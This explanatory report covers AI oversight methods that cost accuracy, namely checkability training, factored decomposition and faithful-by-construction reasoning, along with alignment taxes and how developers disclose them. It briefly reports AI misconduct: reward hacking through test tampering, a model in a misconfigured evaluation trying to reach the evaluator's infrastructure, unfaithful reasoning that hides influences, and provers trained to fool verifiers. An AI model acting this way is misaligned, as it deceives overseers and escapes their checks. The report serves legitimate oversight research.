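# What became of AI oversight methods that cost accuracy

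## What counts as a costly oversight method, and what counts as adoption

An oversight method is a way of training or running an AI model so that people, or other systems they trust, can tell whether the model's work is correct and safe. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a number of these methods and reported that they lowered models' scores. Four can be traced through public sources: training a model to write solutions that are easy to check, splitting a question into pieces that the model answers separately, making a model reason in a form that determines its answer, and rewarding an agent step by step according to an overseer's judgement. It is hard to establish whether any of the four influenced the models that companies release, because developers publish little about training and both "cost" and "adoption" can mean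 several things.

### Why capable models are hard to check

Checking a model's work gets harder as models take on tasks that their overseers could do only slowly, or not at all. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes systems that browse the internet, write and run code, work with other agents and speed up the development of AI itself. No person can read everything such a system does, and an overseer may not understand all of what they do read. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fast sorting program that a very capable model might write and a human programmer could barely follow.

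Most leading models now write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text improves the answers, and overseers can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend further work on monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that this misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

A chain of thought is most informative when it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. That process is hard to observe directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several: a model may change its argument to defend the same answer to two contradictory questions, adjust its reasoning to fit a hint in the prompt, or write steps that contradict its conclusion. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought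 Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead added mistakes to the chain of thought or paraphrased it, then measured how the model's answer changed. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger models were less faithful on most of the tasks. That work predates models that reason at length before replying, which the 2025 paper found to be generally more faithful, though not entirely so.

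Faithful reasoning can still be too long or too strange for a reader to use, so Kirchner and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution regardless of how the model arrived at it. Monitorability is a third property, the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left key factors out of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening.

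Part of the difficulty comes from training. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers refine it with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they do not. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests, and not on whether a person can follow the steps. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, it became accurate, but its solutions looked very unlike human ones, and people under time pressure found them hard to evaluate.

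Outcome rewards also encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way its designers did not want. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. This happens because the score is an imperfect proxy for the goal, a problem that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call goal misspecification in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Models behave similarly outside training. In one cybersecurity evaluation, which AISI had accidentally misconfigured so that no legitimate solution existed, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

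### Three kinds of tax

Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system safe an alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) divides this tax into three parts. Leike was then at OpenAI, working on ChatGPT's predecessors and on how to supervise stronger models.

A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work: researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who supply feedback. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, had cost between 5 and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but the time had fallen to about three months when Leike wrote his essay, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect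 this saving to carry over to much more capable models, which would need different techniques.

A performance tax is a loss of ability, and it is the one that matters most for the four oversight methods. If the original model scores Z on some capability and the safer version scores a lower Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability. A model can therefore carry a tax on translation and none on coding. Leike proposed converting the loss into money by asking how much more computing the safer model needs, at the moment of use, to climb back from Z′ to Z. Written as a formula, with C for the computing that one ordinary answer takes and C′ for what the safer model needs to regain the old score:

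T = 100 × (C′ / C − 1)

The extra computing usually goes to best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a scoring procedure picks the best. If the safer model always needs best-of-2 to match the original, it does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, for a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. This figure counts all four answers, although the 100% figure counts only the additional one. Counting only additional answers gives 3 × 10% = 30%, unless the model first makes one ordinary attempt and then draws four new ones, in which case 40% is right. The difference is small here, but a tax figure is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure used.

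The measure also assumes that more sampling can recover the lost score. If the safer model never produces the right answer to some problem, or if nothing can pick the right answer out of the sample, no value of T describes the loss. Results in accuracy points avoid that assumption but don't measure the cost in money. Kirchner and colleagues report their penalty in accuracy points and call it a legibility tax, a term they credit to Leike. It is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to produce solutions that are easy to check as well as correct. OpenAI researchers later used a similar phrase, the monitorability tax, for the extra computing or lost capability that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning useful to a monitor.

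An alignment tax can be negative. InstructGPT at first did worse than its base model on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and OpenAI removed most of that loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training. But in human evaluations, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because GPT-3 had not been trained to be helpful. A large tax also doesn't always rule a method out. Leike expected models with an alignment tax to do badly in competitive markets, but thought a much larger tax would be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research. If such research would cost 1% of the budget for the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%.

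### The four methods

Checkability training rewards a strong model for writing correct solutions that a much weaker model can verify. Factored decomposition splits a question into subquestions and has the model answer each one in a separate context that does not show the original question. In reasoning that is faithful by construction, the model translates a problem into explicit steps, such as a computer program, and a separate solver carries them out to produce the answer. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step an agent takes according to an overseer's judgement of that step, without adding any reward from later outcomes.

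All four restrict how a model may reach or present its answer. This can generally be expected to lower accuracy, because the best result possible under a restriction is never better than the best result possible without it. But training does not reliably find the best result, so a restriction may not lower accuracy, and may even raise it by steering the model away from bad habits. How much accuracy is lost, and on which tasks, has to be measured by experiment.

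### Grades of adoption

A developer might train a model with one of these methods, apply the method only when the model runs, or keep only one part of it. A yes-or-no answer on adoption would miss these differences, so this report uses six grades to separate the main possibilities.

| Grade | Meaning | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained into a released model | The developer used the method, in recognisable form, to train a model that customers can use | The developer's own account of that model's training |
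| Used around a released model | The developer applies the method when the model runs or when checking its output, without training the model on it | Product or safety documents, or behaviour that outsiders can observe |
| Adopted in altered form | The developer kept part of the method and changed or removed another essential part | A description detailed enough to compare with the original research |
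| Tried and dropped | The developer tested the method for production training and stopped | A statement by someone in a position to know |
| Published only | The method stayed in research | A statement to that effect, or a training account so full that the method would appear in it |
| Not disclosed | Public evidence does not settle the matter | The absence of all of the above |

Each grade applies to one method at one developer at one time. The same method can be "tried and dropped" at one company and "not disclosed" at another, and a company may later return to a method it dropped.

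The third grade takes the most judgement. Kirchner and colleagues observed in 2024 that language models already helped to judge other models' outputs, so a developer's statement that it uses one model to grade another during training doesn't show that it uses checkability training. That method needs a verifier much weaker than the model it checks and a reward for convincing that verifier. But companies rarely copy a research recipe exactly, and if every detail were required, no method would count as adopted. A workable test is whether the feature that made the method useful for oversight survived. For example, having a model write its own subquestions and answer them in full view of the original question may well raise its score, but it fails this test because it lacks the separation that factored decomposition relies on.

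### Reading a developer's silence

A developer's silence about a method is evidence against adoption only to the extent that a developer using the method would have mentioned it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probability of use starts at 50% and that developers not using the method are always silent about it. If developers using it would be silent 80% of the time, silence lowers the probability of use to about 44%. If they would be silent only 10% of the time, it lowers the probability to about 9%.

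The available evidence on disclosure points towards the weaker inference. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators, gave 13 companies a mean score of 41, down 17 points in a year. Some of that fall may reflect stricter criteria for several indicators and the addition of companies that scored poorly. OpenAI and Google scored on none of the indicators for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Anthropic did not prepare its own report, so the index team compiled one. A company that does not disclose its model's size can easily also leave out that a small verifier was used in training.

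Developers have ordinary reasons to withhold information. Bengio and colleagues list reasons for secrecy about training data, including protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and security, and add that secrecy can also hide bad practice. Security is a particular concern for oversight, because a company that explains how it catches misbehaviour also informs anyone who wants to evade the checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the general problem a transparency-security trade-off. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work themselves, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

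Outsiders can learn even less about models that companies keep for their own use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that these models face limited outside oversight even as developers use them to automate AI research. New rules in California, New York and the EU require reports, but some of these are private, so a regulator may know of a method that the public does not. Other information comes from the press. Marcus (2026) writes in *Red Alert* that the news site The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking.

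However, a company that accepts worse performance for the sake of safety has a reason to tell customers and regulators. So when a company doesn't mention such a method, the omission is somewhat stronger evidence that it wasn't used than it would be for, say, a data-cleaning trick. The evidence is strongest when the document describes the relevant stage of training in detail and mentions other methods of the same kind.

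Developers disclose so little directly that judging whether a method was adopted requires several kinds of evidence. Experiments show how large a penalty was for a particular model and task, often a small model or a simple task, but not what companies later did. System cards, the reports in which developers describe a new system's properties and risks, come closest to direct evidence about training, though developers choose what to include. Measurements on released models show how readable or faithful their reasoning is, but they can't identify the training behind it because different methods can produce similar behaviour. Reports of partial reuse can show that part of a method was used elsewhere, but the reason may have been that it raised scores, not that it helped anyone oversee the model. Developers' explanations of their choices are the only direct evidence of motive, and they usually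 come from individuals after the decision, with a company's reputation at stake.

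## Training solutions to be easy to check

Checkability training comes from a problem in the theory of computation, which is how a weak but trusted verifier can rely on a powerful prover that may be giving it false proofs. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues turned this problem into a training exercise for neural networks, the prover-verifier game, and tried it in toy settings. Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models in July 2024, in a project of OpenAI's Superalignment Games team. Three of the paper's six authors had left the company by the time it came out. They used a small model as the verifier in place of a person, reasoning that if it could catch the errors in a strong model's solutions, perhaps people could too.

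### Completeness and soundness

The paper defines checkability by two properties. Completeness requires the prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept every one of those solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution, including those from a prover whose training rewarded it for misleading the verifier. In symbols, let x be a problem and h(x) the honest prover's solution. Let c be 1 if a solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the verifier's score, from 0 for reject to 1 for accept. Then:

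Completeness: for every x, c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every x and every prover s of the same kind as h, if c(x, s(x)) = 0 then v(x, s(x)) = 0

A verifier is useful to an overseer only if it both accepts good solutions and rejects bad ones. It could meet the first requirement alone by accepting everything, or the second by rejecting everything.

Soundness covers only provers "of the same kind", meaning models of the same size and design with the same sort of training, so a verifier that is sound against one generation of models is not guaranteed to be sound against the next. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that completeness conflates being right with being checkable, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give easily checked solutions to the rest.

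No real model meets either definition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and rarely accepts a wrong one under a limited set of attacks.

### One round of training

The team trained on grade-school mathematics problems with known numerical answers and added 100,000 synthetic ones from ChatGPT. The prover and the verifier took turns training, each on its own half of the problems.

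The verifier is trained first, on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and learns to score the right one higher. In the first round, these solutions come from the prover before any reinforcement learning, so their mistakes are accidental. Later rounds add solutions from all the earlier rounds' provers, always with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

Next, reinforcement learning trains the prover while the verifier stays fixed. The prover is a single model prompted to play one of two roles, which the paper calls "helpful" and "sneaky". In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

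In the theoretical version of the game, the reward r depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution fits the role. Write q = 1 if it does (a correct solution in the helpful role, or an incorrect one in the sneaky role) and q = 0 if it does not. The reward must satisfy two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

In words, a solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, a higher score brings a higher reward. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then responds as well as it can, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly those in which completeness and soundness hold. However, the proof assumes a prover that could produce any solution to any problem, and it does not show that training will find a stable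 outcome. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) also found important theoretical limitations in the original 2021 game, the only version that Kirchner and colleagues trained on.

The reward that worked best in practice departs from the theory. The verifier's raw score V has no natural zero, so the researchers compared each solution with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Subtracting the average score of that batch from V gives a relative score, V′. The reward R is then:

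R = a × V′ if V′ is above 0

R = −1 if V′ is 0 or below

Here a is +1 if the solution fits the role and −1 if it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prover writes four solutions in its helpful role and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the relative scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, their rewards are 1.5 and −0.5. The other two get −1 each, even if both are correct. So a wrong solution with a fairly high score can get a higher reward than a correct one with a low score, which breaks the first condition.

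The researchers accepted this because a reward that put correctness first worked worse. When they gave a fixed penalty to every solution that did not fit its role, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart throughout training. They suspect the verifier could then learn to recognise the style of each role instead of looking for errors. Under the reward they kept, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

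In the main experiment, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. Those wrong solutions were added to the verifier's training data, and both models restarted from their original weights for the next round. Tricks that worked in one round mostly stopped working after that, so the prover had to find others.

The sneaky solutions became subtler as a result. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives a problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, which makes the father 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and reached 75 without any arithmetic errors, so a reader who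 checked only the arithmetic would miss the mistake.

### The models and the judges

Both models came from the GPT-4 family. They had light training on written mathematics but not the extensive later training given to released models. In the main experiment, the prover's pretraining, or initial training on text, used about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's. The team also tried verifiers with anywhere from one ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation to the same amount. OpenAI did not publish the models' sizes.

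To test whether solutions that were easy for the small verifier to check were also easy for people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and did not learn whether their judgements were right. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model, from the helpful prover after each round, and from two points in the training of a comparison model trained only to get the right answer. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

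The study left out problems for which a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round. The human results therefore cover only problems that the models solved some of the time. Testing oversight on these problems makes sense because nobody needs to check an answer that is always right, but the effect on an average problem may be smaller.

### What legibility cost

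As the comparison model trained for correctness alone, it began to solve each question in several ways. Its solutions grew longer and, late in training, were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct. Judges became slower, and OpenAI reported that they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. The decline was worst on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a human check would be most useful.

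With checkability training, the helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round, its solutions stayed coherent, and by the end judges could assess them as well as they could assess the starting model's. But this training achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone.

The paper shows the accuracies only as points on a chart. Kim and Lee put them at 60% for checkability training and 80% for correctness-only training. If 60% is halfway between the starting model's accuracy and 80%, the starting model must have scored about 40%.

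| Model | Problems solved | Gain | How well people could judge its solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% (inferred) | none | Well |
| Trained only for correctness | about 80% | about 40 points | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Checkability training | about 60% | about 20 points | About as well as the starting model's |

The legibility tax was therefore about 20 percentage points, a very large loss of accuracy for a commercial product. The checkable model got about 40 problems in 100 wrong, twice as many as the model trained only for correctness.

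This loss is hard to convert into extra compute in the way Leike proposed. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of being right and the verifier always picked a correct solution when there was one, two attempts would succeed 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time. That is more than the 80% needed, so the tax would be at most 100%. But a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, and the verifier sometimes picks the wrong solution, so the real tax would be higher.

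The paper's main chart plots judges' accuracy on a scale from 65% to 85% (guessing would have given 50%), so judges were wrong at least 15% of the time even with the most legible solutions. The 45-second limit caused some of these errors, and the experiment does not show how people with more time would do.

The penalty may also depend heavily on the models. When Kim and Lee ran a similar game with much smaller open models, training for correctness raised accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, while the game raised it only to 22.3%, about a quarter of the gain instead of half. They also changed several details, including the training algorithm and the information available to the sneaky prover, so the comparison is not clean.

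### Where the method worked and where it failed

The verifier became harder to fool. To test this, the researchers trained new provers solely to get wrong answers past it, and counted how many training steps this took. The number generally rose with each round of checkability training. Larger verifiers held up better. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, while one with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained open to some attacks until the fifth round. The researchers say these tests are far from complete, and they did not try many standard attacks on language models.

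Results also depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote long strings of empty phrases about "useful notations". When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. Training behaved similarly across verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause of the failures. They also suspected a real limit, because a verifier can be too weak to check anything, while one too similar to the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily anticipate. If they are right, a developer would have to choose the size gap carefully and might have to find it again for each new model.

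A further experiment helps separate the effects of checkability training from those of ordinary training against an AI grader. The team removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, retraining the verifier after each round on the solutions that had fooled it. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but human judges did not get significantly better at assessing the solutions. This suggests that a grader can improve without making a model's work easier for people to check. But the evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study with only 10 judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month and so may have improved with practice or grown tired.

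The claim that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch as training went on comes from the same pilot. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train models that find errors. But a company that copied their set-up would also train its strongest model to write convincing wrong answers when prompted, unless it used a separate copy of the model for the sneaky role.

The method's most basic limit is that it needs labels for correct answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. These labels are easy to get for school mathematics but hard to get for work that people cannot check themselves. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on many kinds of problem with known answers would stay legible on problems without them. They did not test this, because they used only one dataset, which was fairly easy and had standardised solutions. They also noted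 that some judgements, such as recognising a face, are difficult to justify in words.

### Whether the penalty is unavoidable

Several features of the experiment may have made the penalty larger than necessary. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same model was also learning the sneaky role. The researchers used ChatGPT's default settings for much of the training and did not tune every scheme thoroughly. They also acknowledged that they could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. If a well-chosen early stop would have given a similar balance of accuracy and legibility, ordinary training could have provided some of the benefit of checkability training.

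Their main reservation was that the prover used the same written steps to work out the answer and to justify it to the verifier, so any pressure to make the steps presentable could interfere with solving the problem. They warned that their measurement might therefore be too pessimistic. They proposed letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof.

Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, built such a system by training a "translator" to rewrite a fixed solver's answers for a small verifier. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. But they did not test the solutions on people, and the sample translation they print from the final round leaves out the addition that produces its answer.

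A translator's text can be easy to read without being faithful to the solver's reasoning, so an overseer looking for signs of bad intent still needs the original reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues thought a translator might be better than training the reasoning directly, partly because direct training might teach a model to hide its intentions. Later rules against training on a model's reasoning are also based on this concern.

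Newer work on related training found smaller losses in accuracy. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut a model's reasoning short and had other models continue it. The first model earned reward when the others reached the same answer, right or wrong. This lowered average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks by 3.2 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.2 points for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, both open models.

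Those figures compare each model with itself before training. Kirchner and colleagues instead compared theirs with a model trained for correctness. By that measure, the averages from Sivakumaran and colleagues imply larger losses, of about 6 and 5 points. Sivakumaran and colleagues then added a separate stage that trained the model only on its final answers and left its reasoning alone, which reduced the gap to about 1 and 1.5 points. Combining both goals in a single reward worked much less well and left both models slightly less accurate on average than before any training. This fits the idea that much of the loss of accuracy comes from how the two goals are combined. But the other models in this experiment were about as capable as the one being trained, and none of the training rewarded misleading solutions, so the task was much less demanding than checkability training.

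Some evidence also suggests that stronger models do not become easier for weaker ones to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave weak models progressively longer portions of the reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weak models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in usefulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Because the 12 models differ in many ways besides accuracy, the study cannot show how much legibility any of them lost through training for correctness, or what would have to be given up to restore it.

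When the OpenAI paper came out, Kirchner and his co-author Yining Chen presented it as research, not as part of a product. In an interview for VentureBeat's *OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better* (2024), Kirchner called it "fresh research that we just wrapped up", and Chen said it had potential for aligning future models more intelligent than people. Leike, who had left OpenAI by then, wanted to see it tried on harder tasks and with stronger models, according to Analytics India Magazine's *The Need for Prover-Verifier Games for LLMs*. Later press reports of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI raised the possibility that part of the idea had survived there, though with the aim of improving performance.

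## Splitting questions up and building reasoning that must be followed

A solution can be easy to check without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Several groups tried to fix this by controlling what a model can see while it reasons, or by having a separate program work out the answer from the model's written steps. Researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and universities published the main examples in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI applied a related idea to the inside of a neural network in 2025. These methods had more mixed effects on accuracy than checkability training did, and some scored higher than ordinary methods.

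### One question answered in three ways

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) addresses two ways a chain of thought can mislead. The model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning. Or something in the prompt, such as the user's own guess, may bias the model towards an answer that it then justifies without mentioning that influence. The paper's main remedy is factored decomposition, which has three stages.

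In the decomposition stage, the model reads the question and writes a list of simpler subquestions, some with blanks for the answers to others. In the answering stage, it answers each subquestion that has no blanks, in a fresh context containing only that subquestion and general instructions and examples. The model then fills in the blanks and revises the list, and the two stages alternate until it signals that it has enough information. In the recomposition stage, it sees the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

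One demonstration in the researchers' prompts shows how this differs from other methods. It is a multiple-choice question about the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer, with the choices James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

With an ordinary chain of thought, the model writes that the record holder is LeBron James and his wife is Savannah Brinson, so the answer is Brinson. With chain-of-thought decomposition, an intermediate method, the model writes and answers three questions in turn, about who holds the record, the first name of LeBron James's wife, and Savannah James's maiden name. It does this in a single context, which still contains the original question and the four choices when the model answers each question.

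With factored decomposition, the model first writes three subquestions, asking which player holds the record, who that player's wife is, and what her maiden name is. The second and third have blanks where the names should go. Once the model has answered the first in a fresh context, the second becomes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" At the last step, the model receives only a request for the maiden name of Savannah James, with no answer choices and no sign that the original question is about basketball. If a user had added that the answer was probably Alcindor, that hint would not reach this step unless the model had copied it into the subquestion.

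This takes more computing than an ordinary chain of thought. In this example, the model has to produce eight separate pieces of text (four updates to the list, three answers and the final choice) instead of two. The accuracy figures below don't account for the extra computing.

### What isolation cost

The researchers used a model that Anthropic had built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and trained with human feedback to be helpful. They used instructions and 14 example questions, not further training, to get it to decompose questions. They drew five samples at a time and kept the one that a separate model scored highest.

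The model answered 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require several steps of reasoning, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In the few-shot condition, the prompt included example questions with answers, and the model answered without writing any reasoning.

| Question set | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
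|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Factored decomposition was therefore 4.2 points less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought. A chain of thought raised accuracy by 6.3 points over few-shot answering, while factored decomposition raised it by 2.1, a third as much. The share of wrong answers was 18.2% with factored decomposition, about 30% higher than the 14.0% with a chain of thought.

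Most of this loss seems to come from answering the subquestions in isolation. Chain-of-thought decomposition also uses subquestions, but answers them in a shared context, and it lost only 0.4 points, or about five questions out of 1,200. Factored decomposition lost 3.8 points more. The prompts for the two methods also differed in other ways, so this difference only approximates the effect of isolation.

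The loss in accuracy was fairly similar across the four sets, but the remaining benefit varied. On HotpotQA and StrategyQA, whose questions break naturally into parts, factored decomposition kept half or more of the gain from reasoning. On OpenBookQA it did 2.3 points worse than answering with no written reasoning. That difference is only seven questions, so it may be chance, but it may also be because elementary science questions often have little to split up.

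Radhakrishnan and colleagues also checked samples of the reasoning for errors. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer and then wrote nearly the same subquestion again. Sometimes the answers supported more than one choice. One TruthfulQA question is when you should watch out for vampires, and the right choice is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. The model established that vampires do not exist, but it had framed its subquestions around folklore. The answer to the last one was "During a new moon", and the model chose "in dark places". Chain-of-thought decomposition also got this question wrong.

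The researchers thought training a model to answer through decomposition might reduce or remove the trade-off. When they announced their results, they called the loss an alignment tax but said they had very low confidence that it would generalise. Like Leike, they suggested that developers could still use a method for alignment research and other high-stakes work even if its tax was large. The 4.2-point loss came from prompting one 2023 model to work in an unfamiliar way, so it is a weak guide to what a developer would lose after training a model for the method.

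### Whether the model used its reasoning

The team ran three kinds of test to find out what benefit came with the lost accuracy. The first two came from a companion study by Lanham and colleagues, which Anthropic released at the same time.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for a final answer. If a model gives the same answer after one step as after five, it probably did not need the other four. The researchers plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the original answer, and used the average shortfall from 100% as a score. A higher score means the answer depended on more of the reasoning.

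The corruption test measured how often the answer changed when the model inserted a mistake into one step of the reasoning and continued from there. It did this separately for three randomly chosen steps in each piece of reasoning.

The biased-context tests, adapted from work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, measured how much accuracy fell when the prompt favoured a wrong answer. In one version, the correct choice in every example was A. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer while asking for the model's opinion. The researchers checked samples of the reasoning and found that the model essentially never mentioned these influences, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the written reasoning left out something that affected the answer.

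| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

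Writing subquestions and answering them in isolation seem to have brought different benefits. Writing subquestions, even in a shared context, tripled the effect of an added mistake with almost no loss of accuracy, but it made the model more likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. Only factored decomposition gave much protection against such suggestions, and only it clearly raised the truncation score. The methods differed little on the test in which every answer was A, and the researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise.

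The accuracy penalty also appears to reverse when a user suggests a wrong answer. Subtracting the falls in the last row from the average accuracies gives about 65% for chain of thought and 73% for factored decomposition, the more restricted method. Ordinary benchmarks do not contain such suggestions, so a developer who looked only at benchmark scores would see the accuracy lost to isolation but not this benefit.

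One weakness of these tests is that only factored decomposition used a prompt that told the model, at the recomposition stage, that the subanswers were definitely correct and that it should defer to them entirely. That instruction may account for some of the higher truncation and corruption scores, but it cannot account for the jump from 9.6% to 28.7%, because chain-of-thought decomposition did not use it.

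Even with factored decomposition, much of the model's written reasoning did not affect its answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained a mistake that should almost certainly have changed the answer. A model that fully followed its reasoning would have changed its answer about twice as often as this one did. The researchers had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning, so they could test only for signs that the written version did not match it.

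Another test shows that isolating subquestions can seem more effective than it is. Users described their views before asking a related question, and the researchers counted how often the model disagreed with the user. A model unaffected by the user's views would disagree about half the time. Factored decomposition raised the rate from 4.7% to 14.7%, but the researchers did not count this as greater faithfulness. The model had often discussed the user's views openly, and the researchers suspected that its subquestions had simply left those views out.

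Anthropic does not appear to have published a follow-up that trained a model to use factored decomposition. In the discussion after the announcement, one of the researchers wrote that the teams were already moving away from work on chain of thought.

### Making the answer depend on the steps

In the last step of factored decomposition, the model is given the original question again and can disregard the subanswers. A year earlier, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022), from DeepMind, had described a system that largely prevents this.

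Their system receives a list of facts with each question. In one example, the question is how best to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The facts are that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, that airports have runways, and that congestion usually falls as the number of pathways increases.

A selection model picks facts by writing their labels, such as "sent 3", so it can't make up a fact. An inference model is given the chosen facts, but not the question, and draws a conclusion from them, in this case that an airport runway is a kind of pathway. The system adds this conclusion to the list of facts and, in the next round, combines it with the fact about congestion to conclude that more runways mean less congestion.

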